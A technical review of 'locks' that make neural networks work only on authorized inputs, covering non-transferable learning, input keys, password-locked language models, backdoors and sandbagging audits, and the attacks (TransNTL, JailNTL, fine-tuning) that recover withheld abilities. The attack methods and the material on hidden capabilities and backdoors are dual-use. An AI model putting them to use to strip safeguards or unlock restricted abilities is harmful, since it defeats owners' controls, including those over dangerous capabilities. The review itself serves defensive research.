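# Models that work only on authorized inputs, and what an attacker with the weights can extract

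## What it means for a model to work only on authorized inputs

A neural network's owner can build it to answer accurately on inputs the owner permits, called authorized inputs, and poorly on the rest, so that it is worth little to anyone else who gets hold of it. Any mechanism with this effect is called a lock. Owners have two main reasons to want one. A trained model is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and some models have abilities, such as advanced virology, that a developer may want to reserve for vetted users.

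Locks are a small part of the research on protecting models as intellectual property. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed this research and found that most of it was passive. In passive protection, the owner plants a watermark, a secret behaviour that can be used after a theft to prove that a suspect model is a copy. A lock is active because it aims to make the stolen model useless. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still listed the shortage of such proactive defences among the gaps in protecting image and video generators.

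### Networks, weights and access

A network is a function that takes an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output *f*(*x*; *w*), where *w* is the network's weights, a list of sometimes billions of numbers. The network is made of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function such as max(0, *z*) to each sum. The results are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. Activations are the network's internal features. In an image classifier, for example, one activation may respond to edges and another to the texture of fur.

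Training sets a network's weights. The developer feeds in examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss function, and repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a classifier the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −(1/*N*) Σ log *f*(correct class of *xᵢ*), which averages over *N* examples and is small when the network gives the correct class a high score. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on little data. Training fits the network to whatever answers the developer supplies, true or false. If the developer pairs one group of inputs with correct answers and another with wrong ones, a large network will fit both, because it has more than enough capacity.

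Someone with black-box access, such as a customer of a hosted service, can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone with white-box access has the architecture (the plan of the layers) and all the weights, either from downloading an openly released model or from stealing the file. They can read every activation, change any weight and fine-tune the model for as long as they like without the owner knowing.

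Papers also use "white-box" in other senses, which affects what their security claims mean. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the word in its taxonomy of attacks for full knowledge of a system, including its training data, so a thief who has the weights but not the data counts as "gray-box". Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, call their adversary white-box because it knows the architecture and the training inputs, although it only sends queries and never reads the victim's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the word for an inspector who receives the complete network and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. A guarantee against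 an inspector who only examines the network does not cover a thief who wants to alter the model and use it.

### What counts as authorized, and what everyone else gets

The most familiar way to authorize an input is to include a secret in it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt. For image classifiers, *IDEA* (2024) embeds a key in the picture. In both cases, anyone who knows the secret can use the model on any input and can share the secret with others.

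In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to control what data a model works on as well as who uses it. Their method keeps accuracy on one kind of data (the source domain) and destroys it on another (the target domain). For example, a company might train a recommendation system on adults' data and want it to fail for teenagers. An input is authorized if it resembles the source data, so there is no password to leak, but an attacker who can make target data resemble source data can bypass the restriction.

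In other schemes, the inputs look the same for everyone, and the owner's secret changes the model instead. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, trained language models that anyone may download and run as ordinary public models. A key, consisting of a list of swaps, rearranges about 5% of the parameters and unlocks further abilities. The key for their 650-million-parameter model is less than 13 kilobytes. The survey by Xue and colleagues also lists hardware versions, including one that encrypts the weights with a key tied to a single physical device.

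A locked model must also respond to unauthorized users in some way, such as by refusing or by answering at random. El Feghali and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which a language model declines every instruction that arrives without the key. *ActiveGuard* (2021), a scheme for image classifiers, adds a control layer that returns random labels to unauthorized users. Their accuracy falls from 99.15% to 8.92% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and from 91.46% to 10% on small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Pushing accuracy far below chance can be a mistake, because anyone could get the right answers from a two-class model that was always wrong by reversing its output.

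Greenblatt and colleagues chose the third option, imitation of a weaker model. In their coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to reproduce the poor answers of a model with 1 billion whenever the password was missing. Imitation reveals less to an outsider than the other options. A refusal shows that something is being withheld, and random labels from an expensive product make this nearly as obvious, but a model that imitates a weaker one just looks mediocre. However, its answers are still of some use to people without permission, because they imitate those of a real, though weak, model.

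### Where the two behaviours divide

A locked network behaves one way with the key and another way without it, and a seam is any observable difference that shows where the two behaviours divide. The most obvious seam is in the outputs, since the network labels the same photograph sensibly with the key and senselessly without it. A black-box user can see this seam only by finding an input on each side of it, and if the lock has a good secret, that requires already having the secret.

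A model can separate two kinds of input in its activations, but only someone with access to its internals can see the separation. Jia and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, and watermarked it by training it to give a wrong label to any image with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner. They found that watermarked images activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. Ordinary training produced this separation without anyone designing it, and the same happened in a deeper network. *AuthNet* (2024) creates the separation deliberately, using certain neurons as "authentication bits" that take different values for legitimate and illegitimate inputs. The layers after them spread the difference until it changes the prediction.

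The weights can reveal a lock before anyone runs the model. After El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the keyed part of their models, the weights there differed enough in size from the rest that a simple threshold could pick out the keyed units with an F1 score of about 54%. (F1 combines the share of flagged units that are keyed with the share of keyed units that are flagged; a perfect detector scores 100%.) The threshold detects keyed units poorly, but it does pick up a real signal, and the researchers warn that a stronger attack could use that signal to narrow the search.

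### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker may want to *detect* whether the model has a lock, *remove* the lock so that it no longer operates, *recover* the withheld ability by getting good answers without the secret (also called unlocking), or *copy* the model to own a working duplicate. These are separate goals, and achieving one often achieves none of the others.

The threshold on weight sizes indicates roughly which units the key moves, but not where each of them goes, and the number of possible rearrangements grows combinatorially. Knowing part of the key hardly helps. When El Feghali and colleagues applied random portions of the correct key to a model that had memorized 400 invented biographies, accuracy stayed near zero until they applied more than 90% of the key.

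*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that hide their abilities during evaluation (sandbagging) and another team tried to find them. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden performance, but it was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who saw a score rise could not tell whether the model had been hiding an ability or had just learned it. Greenblatt and colleagues make a related distinction between a model that *exhibits* a capability, meaning it performs well on representative inputs, and one that *possesses* it, meaning some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking for the work of a professional translator is reasonable in this sense, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies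 the ability being tested. Fine-tuning can also supply an ability instead of revealing one, a difference that matters to an auditor but not to an attacker.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen. They build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program *P* should add and subtract numbers modulo *n* but errs on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, one draws a random number *u*, has *P* compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results, so that *u* cancels. One repeats this with fresh values of *u* and takes the majority answer. No step searches for the errors, and a fault planted at the pair (*x*, *y*) hardly matters because *P* is almost never given that pair. The researchers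 prove versions of this for backdoored models when the true answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple Boolean functions, which is far from the case for photographs or prose. The method also needs a model that is right on most inputs. Without the secret, a locked model is wrong on most inputs, so the method would remove its correct answers and keep the wrong ones.

In query extraction, the attacker collects inputs, has the victim model label them and trains a new model on the labels. Jia and colleagues found that such copies reproduce the task well but mostly lose a conventional watermark, because the attacker's ordinary queries don't trigger it. Duplicating the weights file, by contrast, copies the model exactly, including the lock, so the thief still gets bad answers.

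### A password check in front of a network

The simplest lock requires no special training. A company wraps an ordinary classifier *N* in a few lines of code. The program receives an input and a password, scrambles the password with a one-way function, and compares the result with a stored value. If they match, it returns *N*'s answer; otherwise it returns a random label.

Against black-box users this is excellent. With a random password of 128 bits, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting it. Query extraction fails as well, since random labels carry no information about *N*. Only detection succeeds, and it is trivial. (A customer who has the password can still train a copy on *N*'s answers, and no password check prevents that.)

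Someone who holds the program can find the comparison and delete it without knowing the password. The one-way function protects only the password, and *N* is stored intact in the file. Software crackers have long done the same to commercial programs by altering the branch that checks for a licence.

Building the check out of neurons does little to stop an attacker who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, start with a similar test, but use it to trigger a backdoor. They divide the input's coordinates into *n* groups and choose a secret string of *n* bits. An input passes if, in every group, the number of non-negative coordinates is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. Any given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the random choice of secret, but someone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping the signs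 of at most *n* coordinates. A final gate outputs the backdoor's answer if the input passes and the ordinary network's answer if it fails. Neurons can compute any logical circuit, so the whole construction can be a neural network. It becomes a lock if the gate instead outputs *N*'s answer when the input passes and noise when it fails. Queries will almost never reveal the test, but, as the researchers point out, anyone who looks at the network's structure can see it. The attacker can then bypass the test by connecting *N* straight to the output.

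Encrypting *N* with the password would stop a thief who has only the file. But somebody has to decrypt *N* to run it, and whoever controls the machine then has the unencrypted network.

This is the reason for interest in locks inside the weights, where one set of numbers produces both behaviours and there is no separate *N* to extract. The hope is that an attacker cannot separate the two behaviours if nobody can find the boundary between them. Greenblatt and colleagues' attack on their own password-locked models gives a reason for doubt. They did not look for a boundary. They fine-tuned the models on a few good demonstrations, in some tasks a single one, and recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. The central question about any such lock is therefore whether hiding the boundary also protects the ability behind it.

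## Training a model to fail on one kind of data

Non-transferable learning (NTL), a method from Wang and colleagues, ties a model to its source domain by training a single network to answer well on the source domain and fail on the target domain. The restriction is built into the network's weights.

### The training objective

Wang and colleagues divide a classifier into two parts. A feature extractor, Φ, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a smaller classifier, Ω, turns the features into a probability for each class. Training uses equal numbers of source and target images, all correctly labeled, and computes three quantities from them.

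The source loss, L_S, measures how far the model's predictions on source images are from the correct labels, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This equals the cross-entropy when each label names a single class. The loss is 0 when the model is certain and correct, and about 2.3 when it guesses evenly among ten classes. The target loss, L_A, is the same measure on target images.

A basic lock needs only the source-domain loss L_S and the target-domain loss L_A. Training would minimize L_S − min(β, α·L_A), where the minus sign rewards errors on the target domain, α scales the reward and β caps it. Without the cap, the reward could grow without limit and outweigh the source term, because a model can always raise its loss by becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

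The third quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the two domains lie in the model's features. Write *s* and *s*′ for the features of two source images, *t* and *t*′ for those of two target images, and *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²) for a similarity that is near 1 when two lists of features are close and near 0 when they are far apart. Then

MMD = average *k*(*s*, *s*′) − 2 × average *k*(*s*, *t*) + average *k*(*t*, *t*′).

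If the two domains have the same features, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. If each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other, it approaches 2. The full objective, which training minimizes, is

L_S − min(β, α·L_A·L_dis), with L_dis = min(β′, α′·MMD).

Wang and colleagues set α = α′ = 0.1 and β = β′ = 1. Suppose that partway through training the source loss L_S is 0.2, the target loss L_A is 4 and the MMD is 1. The model then typically gives the correct class a probability of about 82% on source images and 2% on target images. The feature term is L_dis = min(1, 0.1 × 1) = 0.1, the reward is min(1, 0.1 × 4 × 0.1) = 0.04, and the objective is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. Doubling either the target loss or the MMD would lower the objective to 0.12. Because the reward multiplies the two, it would be zero for a model whose features were identical for both domains, however badly the model failed on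 the target.

The reason for adding the feature term comes from information theory. Let *z* be the features of an image *x*, *y* its label and *n* the domain it comes from, and let I(*a*; *b*) be the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how much one tells about the other. Researchers who want a classifier to work everywhere try to make I(*z*; *n*) small, so that the features ignore the domain. NTL needs it to be large. Since the label and domain affect the features only through the image, I(*z*; *x*) is at least I(*z*; *n*) + I(*z*; *y*|*n*), and so

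I(*z*; *n*) ≤ I(*z*; *x*) − I(*z*; *y*|*n*).

Raising the target loss shrinks the last term and so raises the ceiling on I(*z*; *n*). But a higher ceiling does not push up the quantity beneath it. Φ could go on producing much the same features for both domains while Ω alone learned to treat them differently, and an attacker could then restore the target domain by retraining Ω on a few labelled target images. The MMD term acts on the features directly. (The entangled watermarks of Jia and colleagues make the opposite choice and pull the features of two behaviours together.)

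On five collections of handwritten, printed and synthetic digits, the lock reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by between 1% and 2.3% on the source domain and by about 80% on the target. Target accuracy fell most, from 97.0% to 11.7%, when the source was MNIST-M, which puts MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and the target was plain MNIST. Source accuracy in that test fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. The exact settings mattered little. With photographs from the STL-10 collection as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target, target accuracy fell to 11.1% even at α = 0.01.

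### When the owner does not know the target

An owner often cannot list in advance the data that unauthorized users will bring. For this case, Wang and colleagues generate target data from the source data. They train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images from random noise and a chosen label, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones and predict their class.

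Once the generator imitates the source domain, the researchers train it further to raise the MMD between generated and real images up to a set limit, while a cross-entropy term keeps the images recognizable as members of their class. Five limits, from 0.1 to 0.5, give images at five distances from the source. Because the generator would otherwise always move away from the source in the same direction, the researchers also freeze a growing part of it in four stages, which makes it move in other directions. The objective then uses the generated images in place of the target data.

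With MNIST as the source, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 98.9% but fell to between 11.0% and 20.8% on four other digit collections that were not used to train the lock. But a model locked to synthetic digits still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% without the lock. Training on generated data can only block the kinds of input that the generator happens to produce.

The same procedure can train a model to work only on inputs that carry a mark. Wang and colleagues add a faint regular pattern to the red channel of the source images, treat the marked images as the source domain, and treat everything else, including the unmarked originals, as the target. On MNIST, the resulting model scored 98.5% on marked source images and averaged 13.0% on the rest. They left it to later work to make the mark hard to forge.

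### Other ways to make the target fail

Later methods mostly keep the source loss and change the part that worsens performance on the target domain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Model Barrier* that the MMD compares whole domains without regard to class, and so weakens the model's ability to tell source classes apart. Their method, CUTI-domain, drops the MMD and adds a third set of data close to the border between the domains.

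CUTI-domain borrows from research on style transfer. The mean and variance of a layer's features capture much of an image's style, such as its texture, brightness and background, while the features that remain after normalizing capture its content. In each of the network's five blocks, the method passes the mean and standard deviation of the source features through a small learned layer, then uses the results to shift and rescale the features of target images. The resulting hybrids have the content of target images and roughly the style of source images. The model learns to be right on source images in every pass over the data, and to be wrong on hybrids in one pass and on real target images in the next. Because the hybrids are closer to the source images than real target images are, training on them is meant to draw a tighter boundary around the data on which the model works. CUPI-domain,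 from *Say No to Freeloader* (2024), extends the idea to features from several levels of the network and keeps memory banks of typical features for each domain.

All of these methods maximize an error, and training can fail to converge when that error has no upper limit. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys several methods that avoid this problem by giving the model a specific wrong answer to learn. The simplest, DSO, replaces each label *y* with *y* + 1, so a cat is labeled as the next class in the list. This trains smoothly, but if the model learned the rule perfectly, anyone who noticed the pattern could unlock it by subtracting 1 from its answers.

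H-NTL first trains a model to separate the content of images from their style. It then trains the locked network to predict from content on the source domain and from style on the target domain. If style is roughly independent of what an image shows, predictions based on it carry little information about the right class, and there is no fixed rule an attacker could reverse to recover that class.

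SOPHON is designed to resist an attacker who will fine-tune the model on target data. During training, it repeatedly simulates several steps of this fine-tuning, adds up the target loss after each step, and adjusts the starting weights to keep the total high. For classifiers, its substitute goal is either an inverted label or equal probability for every class; for image generators, it is a blank output. Non-transferable pruning instead deletes weights to change the model's features. It lowers a statistic called Fisher's discriminant on the target domain, which brings the class averages closer together and spreads each class out, so that the classes overlap.

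### How the locks perform before an attack

Hong, Xiang and Liu also built a benchmark, NTLBench, and ran five methods on nine groups of datasets under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain small photographs of the same ten classes at different original resolutions, an ordinary model scored 88.2% on its source domain and 65.7% on the target. NTL scored 83.9% and 9.9%. H-NTL lost the least accuracy on the source domain, scoring 87.2% there and 9.9% on the target.

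DomainNet is a harder dataset. Its six domains include sketches, paintings and photographs, and ordinary training reached only 45.6% accuracy on the source and 9.9% on the target. NTL cut target accuracy to 1.4%, but source accuracy fell to 7.6%, so the model lost most of its authorized use to prevent unauthorized use that was already poor. CUPI-domain kept only 0.8% on the source, while H-NTL kept 33.3%. Hong, Xiang and Liu score a method by averaging its source accuracy with its target error. By that measure, the ordinarily trained model scores 67.9 on DomainNet, ahead of H-NTL at 65.6 and NTL at 53.1.

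On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects, NTL had the opposite problem. It kept source accuracy at 64.8%, close to the 66.4% of an ordinarily trained model, but lowered target accuracy only from 36.9% to 32.4%. The results on digits and small photographs, which make up most of the evidence for these methods, are therefore a poor guide to how the methods would perform on a commercial model with many classes.

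### Why slightly altered source images give the lock away

In early tests of NTL, Wang and colleagues tried six techniques for removing watermarks, including 200 rounds of fine-tuning on 30% of the training data, and none restored the withheld performance. But fine-tuning on source images does little to change a locked model, because the model already gets those images right and the loss doesn't include its behaviour on the target domain.

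Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found a better attack by testing locked models on data from neither the source nor the target domain. Small changes to source images triggered the lock, although an owner who names a specific target would expect the model to behave normally on all other data. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to MNIST digits, an ordinary classifier still classified 95.6% of them correctly. Accuracy was 66.1% for a classifier locked with NTL against MNIST-M and 9.1%, about chance, for one locked with CUTI-domain. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the accuracy of both kinds of locked model to about 10%, while the ordinary model stayed above 97%.

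The locked models became more confident as an image got noisier, whereas ordinary models become less confident. They also tended to give every noisy image the same label, the one they gave to nearly all target images. This explains why locked models so often score close to 10% on ten-class problems, where a single label is correct for about a tenth of the images.

Hong, Shen and Liu trace this behaviour to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The locked models sit in a sharp minimum on the source domain, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and in a relatively flat one on the target domain. Flat minima tend to go with behaviour that generalizes to new data. The training was meant to make the models fail only on the target domain, but the failure spreads widely beyond it, and the models answer correctly only on clean source images.

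The model treats source and target data very differently, and someone can look for this difference without having any target data. If the model returns its raw scores, a user can add noise to a permitted image and see whether confidence rises. The separation is even easier to see with the weights. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes how NTL maps target data to a cluster far from the source data in both the outputs and the intermediate features, which is what the MMD term rewards.

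### TransNTL and the proposed defence

The attack that Hong, Shen and Liu built on this finding, TransNTL, needs the weights and a small part of the source data, but nothing from the target. Since noisy source images trigger the same failure as target images, the attacker can practise on them. Each step of the attack does the following:

1. It fine-tunes on clean source images with their correct labels, which preserves the permitted ability.
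2. It distorts the same images with additive noise, multiplicative noise and blur, and finds the distortion that moves the model's predictions furthest from its predictions on the clean versions. Training then pulls the distorted predictions back towards the clean ones, so the model acts as its own teacher.
3. It looks for the small change to the weights that would raise the combined loss most, and computes the update from there. This favours flat minima and widens the island.

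With CIFAR-10 as source and STL-10 as target, the attack's first component alone left an NTL model's target accuracy at 10.1%. Adding the second raised it to 44.8%, and adding the third raised it to 49.7%. On a CUTI-domain model, target accuracy reached 62.3% under the full attack, compared with 68.5% for a model that never had a lock. The attacker used a tenth of the source training data, about 800 images. Source accuracy fell by 1.6 points for NTL and 4.1 for CUTI-domain.

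TransNTL also removes NTL watermarks, which let an owner prove theft by showing that a model fails on images with a secret mark. On VisDA, a dataset of rendered 3D objects and real photographs in 12 classes, the attack raised an NTL model's accuracy on marked images from 16.3% to 85.3%.

NTLBench confirmed the result for all five methods, again with 10% of the source training data. The table gives each lock's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 before and after three attacks from Hong, Xiang and Liu. Each cell shows source accuracy, then target accuracy, in per cent. For adaptation without labels, the table shows the results of whichever of six techniques gave the highest target accuracy.

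| Method | Before attack | TransNTL | Fine-tuning all weights on labelled target data | Adaptation on unlabelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 / 9.9 | 81.7 / 44.3 | 13.9 / 17.6 | 71.5 / 52.8 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 / 10.7 | 81.3 / 61.0 | 10.1 / 8.8 | 76.1 / 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.3 / 63.7 | 84.7 / 53.3 | 85.0 / 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 / 24.8 | 83.8 / 60.1 | 68.0 / 72.9 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
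| CUPI-domain | 86.0 / 11.3 | 83.1 / 60.6 | 51.9 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 43.6 |

An unlocked model scores 65.7% on the target, so TransNTL restored about 96% of the target accuracy that H-NTL had removed and about 62% of what NTL had removed. With SOPHON, source accuracy also rose by 14 points, so the attacker ended up with a better model than the owner had released.

These figures probably overstate how much the stolen weights help an attacker. In Hong, Shen and Liu's experiments, the classifiers started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An attacker with 800 labelled source images could fine-tune those public weights and get some accuracy on the target domain without stealing anything. Neither paper's main results include that comparison. It matters less for judging whether the lock holds, because the lock has failed if a locked model recovers to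 within a few points of an unlocked one.

As a defence, Hong, Shen and Liu propose that the owner repair the damage before releasing the model by adding the second component of the attack to the original training. The model then learns to give the same answers on distorted source images as on clean ones while still failing on the target. They tested this on CUTI-domain, the more vulnerable of the two methods they attacked. With CIFAR-10 as source and STL-10 as target, the defence worked completely, keeping target accuracy at 10.0% after TransNTL. On VisDA it helped only partly. The attack raised target accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, compared with 31.2% for the undefended lock and 34.0% for a model with no lock.

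The defence removes the weakness that TransNTL exploits, because distorted source images no longer work as substitutes for target images. It is less clear whether the defence stops other attacks. It trains on the kinds of distortion that TransNTL applies, so an attacker might do better with other kinds, and an attacker who has real target images does not need substitutes.

### Attacks with target data

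Fine-tuning on labelled target images seems the most direct attack, and the benchmark tested it using a tenth of the training set. The results varied widely by method. SOPHON, which was designed to resist this attack, recovered to 72.9% on the target, above the unlocked model, which had never trained on target data. H-NTL and CUPI-domain recovered to more than 50%. But NTL and CUTI-domain collapsed on both domains, leaving the attacker with a nearly useless model. Reinitializing the last layer before fine-tuning helped with NTL, which reached 37.8% on the target, but did little for CUTI-domain, which reached 15.9%.

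Despite the collapse, the other columns of the table show that those two locks had not destroyed the ability for good. TransNTL brought CUTI-domain back to 61.0% without any target data, and adaptation without labels brought it to 63.8%. The collapse more likely happened because the sharp minimum on the source domain makes ordinary fine-tuning unstable, since the first few updates throw the weights out of it. An attacker whose fine-tuning ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original weights with gentler settings.

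The benchmark also bears on the reason for the MMD term. Wang and colleagues feared that without it an attacker could restore the target domain by retraining the classifier on top of unchanged features. When Hong, Xiang and Liu retrained only the last layer on labelled target data, NTL did stay at about 10%. But so did CUTI-domain and H-NTL, and CUPI-domain stayed at about 12%, although none of the three has a term that pushes features apart. Training for wrong outputs seems to change the features enough by itself. (The classifiers in the original NTL design have three layers on top of the features, so this is a slightly weaker attack than the one Wang and colleagues had in mind.)

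Labelled target data may be hard to get, especially for someone who wants the model in order to label that data. Source-free domain adaptation needs neither labels nor source data. Its techniques train a model on unlabelled images, for example by treating its more reliable guesses as labels. Wang and colleagues predicted that these techniques would fail on NTL models. The prediction was reasonable, because a model that gives nearly every target image the same label makes few reliable guesses.

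The prediction held for some techniques and failed for others. PLUE raised target accuracy to 52.8% for NTL and 63.8% for CUTI-domain, more than labelled fine-tuning did in both cases. CoWA added at most three points to any of the five locking methods. AdaContrast and DIFO left NTL and CUTI-domain at about 9% accuracy on both domains, but DIFO was the most effective of the six techniques against H-NTL. An attacker who tried all six would have reached more than 40% target accuracy against every locking method, provided they could tell which attempt had worked, which takes at least a handful of labelled target images.

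### Disguising the input instead of changing the model

Keeping a model on a server would block all these attacks, because they alter the weights, but it may not block an attack that alters the inputs. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) attacks locked models with only black-box access. Its method, JailNTL, changes the images and leaves the model as it is. It needs 1% of the source data, unlabelled target images and the model's raw output scores.

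The attacker trains a network, the disguiser, to redraw target images so that they look like source images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the disguised images from real source images, while the disguiser learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. With only this training, the disguiser could turn every picture into the same convincing source image, so the attacker adds a third network that reconstructs the original from the disguised version. This forces the disguiser to preserve what the picture shows. The attacker also trains the same setup in the opposite direction, from source to target.

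JailNTL then uses the locked model's outputs to train the disguiser. Locked models are unusually confident on target images and give most of them the same label, so the disguiser also learns to alter these images until the model's confidence and mix of labels match those for real source images. Because the attacker cannot compute gradients through a model on someone else's server, JailNTL estimates them by making small changes to the images and measuring how the model's scores change.

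With CIFAR-10 as source and STL-10 as target, JailNTL's disguise raised target accuracy from 9.8% to 61.4% for NTL and from 9.0% to 64.7% for CUTI-domain. TransNTL, given the weights and the same 1% of source data, reached 27.2% and 60.3%. With the two datasets swapped, JailNTL reached only 39.8% and 43.5%, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that STL-10's higher resolution makes it harder to imitate. On VisDA, where the disguiser has to make photographs look like computer renderings, JailNTL reached 21.7% and 25.4%. TransNTL was the stronger attack against CUTI-domain both on VisDA and with STL-10 as source.

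Guidance from the model helped but was not essential. When Xiang and colleagues trained the disguiser on the two sets of images alone, its accuracy on the first task still reached 59.6% against NTL and 64.0% against CUTI-domain. An attacker could therefore prepare the whole disguise offline without querying the victim, so the owner would see no unusual traffic. The reconstruction step mattered far more. The paper's supplement reports that accuracy was 28.3% and 14.9% without reconstruction and the reverse direction. It also reports that halving the source data to 0.5% still gave 54.6% and 63.0%.

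Authorized users are best placed to do this. They already have the model and some source data, and they may well have other data they want to use it on. Repairing the model's behaviour on noisy images would not obviously stop them. Perfectly disguised data would be indistinguishable from the data the owner has promised to serve. JailNTL recovers the withheld ability through the part of the model that works, without removing the lock.

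### Newer methods

Recent work has moved to larger models and mostly considers a different attacker, one who fine-tunes the model on the forbidden material. *Patronus* (2025) presents a defence for text-to-image models. It argues that existing methods for resisting fine-tuning had focused on simple classification and did not transfer easily to text-to-image models, which have several components and extensive pre-training.

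Two papers intervene during a language model's initial training. *DETER* (2026) suppresses one subject, such as medicine, during part of that training, and measures how much medical text an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model matches an unrestricted one. For the same loss of general performance, larger models could require more text. Beyond a certain strength, suppression mostly damaged general performance and added little resistance. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) concentrates training in a small subset of the weights and keeps the list of those weights secret. Fine-tuning without the list changes all the weights at once, which fits badly with how the model was trained and so tends to work poorly. Both methods make it harder for attackers to fine-tune a model on their own data, and how much harder this can be made is a question for any model with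 public weights.

IP-CLIP's aim is closer to NTL's. It restricts a vision–language model, which relates pictures to text, to permitted domains by adding a prompt module to a frozen copy of the original. *SIF* (2026) points out that the design does not consider changes users might make to the model. Because freezing leaves the original weights intact, someone who has the file could presumably remove the module, much as a software cracker deletes a password check.

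As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tested a 2026 method against TransNTL. The best evidence that a lock between kinds of data can withstand this attack is still Hong, Shen and Liu's repaired version of CUTI-domain, which withstood it on one pair of datasets but not on the other.

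## Passwords and keys placed in the input

If a model is locked to certain kinds of data, anyone who can make forbidden data resemble permitted data can bypass the lock. Requiring a secret in the input prevents this, because the user must know the secret. Researchers have hidden such secrets in images, network activations and prompt text. An attacker who has the weights can try to find the secret or retrain the network to work without it.

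### Pictures scrambled with a secret key

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, trained an image classifier entirely on scrambled pictures. Their program divides each picture into square blocks and rearranges the colour values within every block in the same secret order. Authorized users scramble their pictures in the same way before classifying them. The network does badly on ordinary pictures because it has learned only from scrambled ones, not because it was trained to fail.

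On CIFAR-10, with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the classifier scored 92.3% with the right key, 20.0% with a wrong key and 27.1% on plain pictures. An ordinary classifier scored 95.5%. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels raised accuracy to 94.7% with the right key, but also to 34.4% on plain pictures. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels lowered accuracy to 87.0% with the right key and 15.7% on plain pictures.

The block size also determines how many keys are possible. A block of 2 by 2 pixels holds 12 colour values, which have about 479 million possible orders. A thief with the weights could plausibly try them all on a few labelled pictures. A block of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values and about 10⁶¹ orders, far too many to try. But if accuracy rises as a guess gets closer to the right order, the thief can improve a guess step by step. AprilPyone and Kiya raised this possibility and left it to later work.

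AprilPyone and Kiya did test fine-tuning. Their attacker invents a new key, scrambles some training pictures with it and retrains the stolen network on them for 30 passes. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, accuracy reached 13.3% with 100 pictures and 45.5% with 1,000. They conclude that the lock resists fine-tuning, and an attacker with so little data does end up with a poor classifier. But they did not train a fresh network on the same 1,000 pictures, so the figures don't show how much the stolen weights helped. The test may also have made the attack harder than necessary, since an attacker has no reason to invent a key and could fine-tune on plain pictures.

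### A key check inside the network

*AuthNet* describes a way to add a key to a finished classifier without changing its structure. The procedure has three steps:

1. The owner splits the network into a head and a tail, and picks the activations at the end of the head that are usually weakest. These become the authentication bits. About 5% of the layer is enough.
2. The owner freezes the head and searches for a key, which consists of a mask that multiplies the picture and an offset that adds to it. A good key raises each authentication bit by two or three times the layer's largest average activation and leaves the other activations roughly as they were.
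3. The owner fine-tunes the tail on keyed pictures with their correct labels and on plain pictures with random labels.

VGG13, a standard image network, had 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before locking. After locking, it had 87.0% with the key and 23.0% without it. A much stronger signal, 50 times the layer's largest average activation, lowered accuracy without the key to 11.6%, but also lowered accuracy with the key to 81.1%. The tail needs several layers to learn to distinguish inputs with the key from those without it. When the researchers split the network close to its output, accuracy without the key was still 77.9%.

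The lock works well against query extraction. A copy trained on the answers the locked VGG13 gives without the key reached 26.5%, compared with 85.6% for a copy of the unprotected network.

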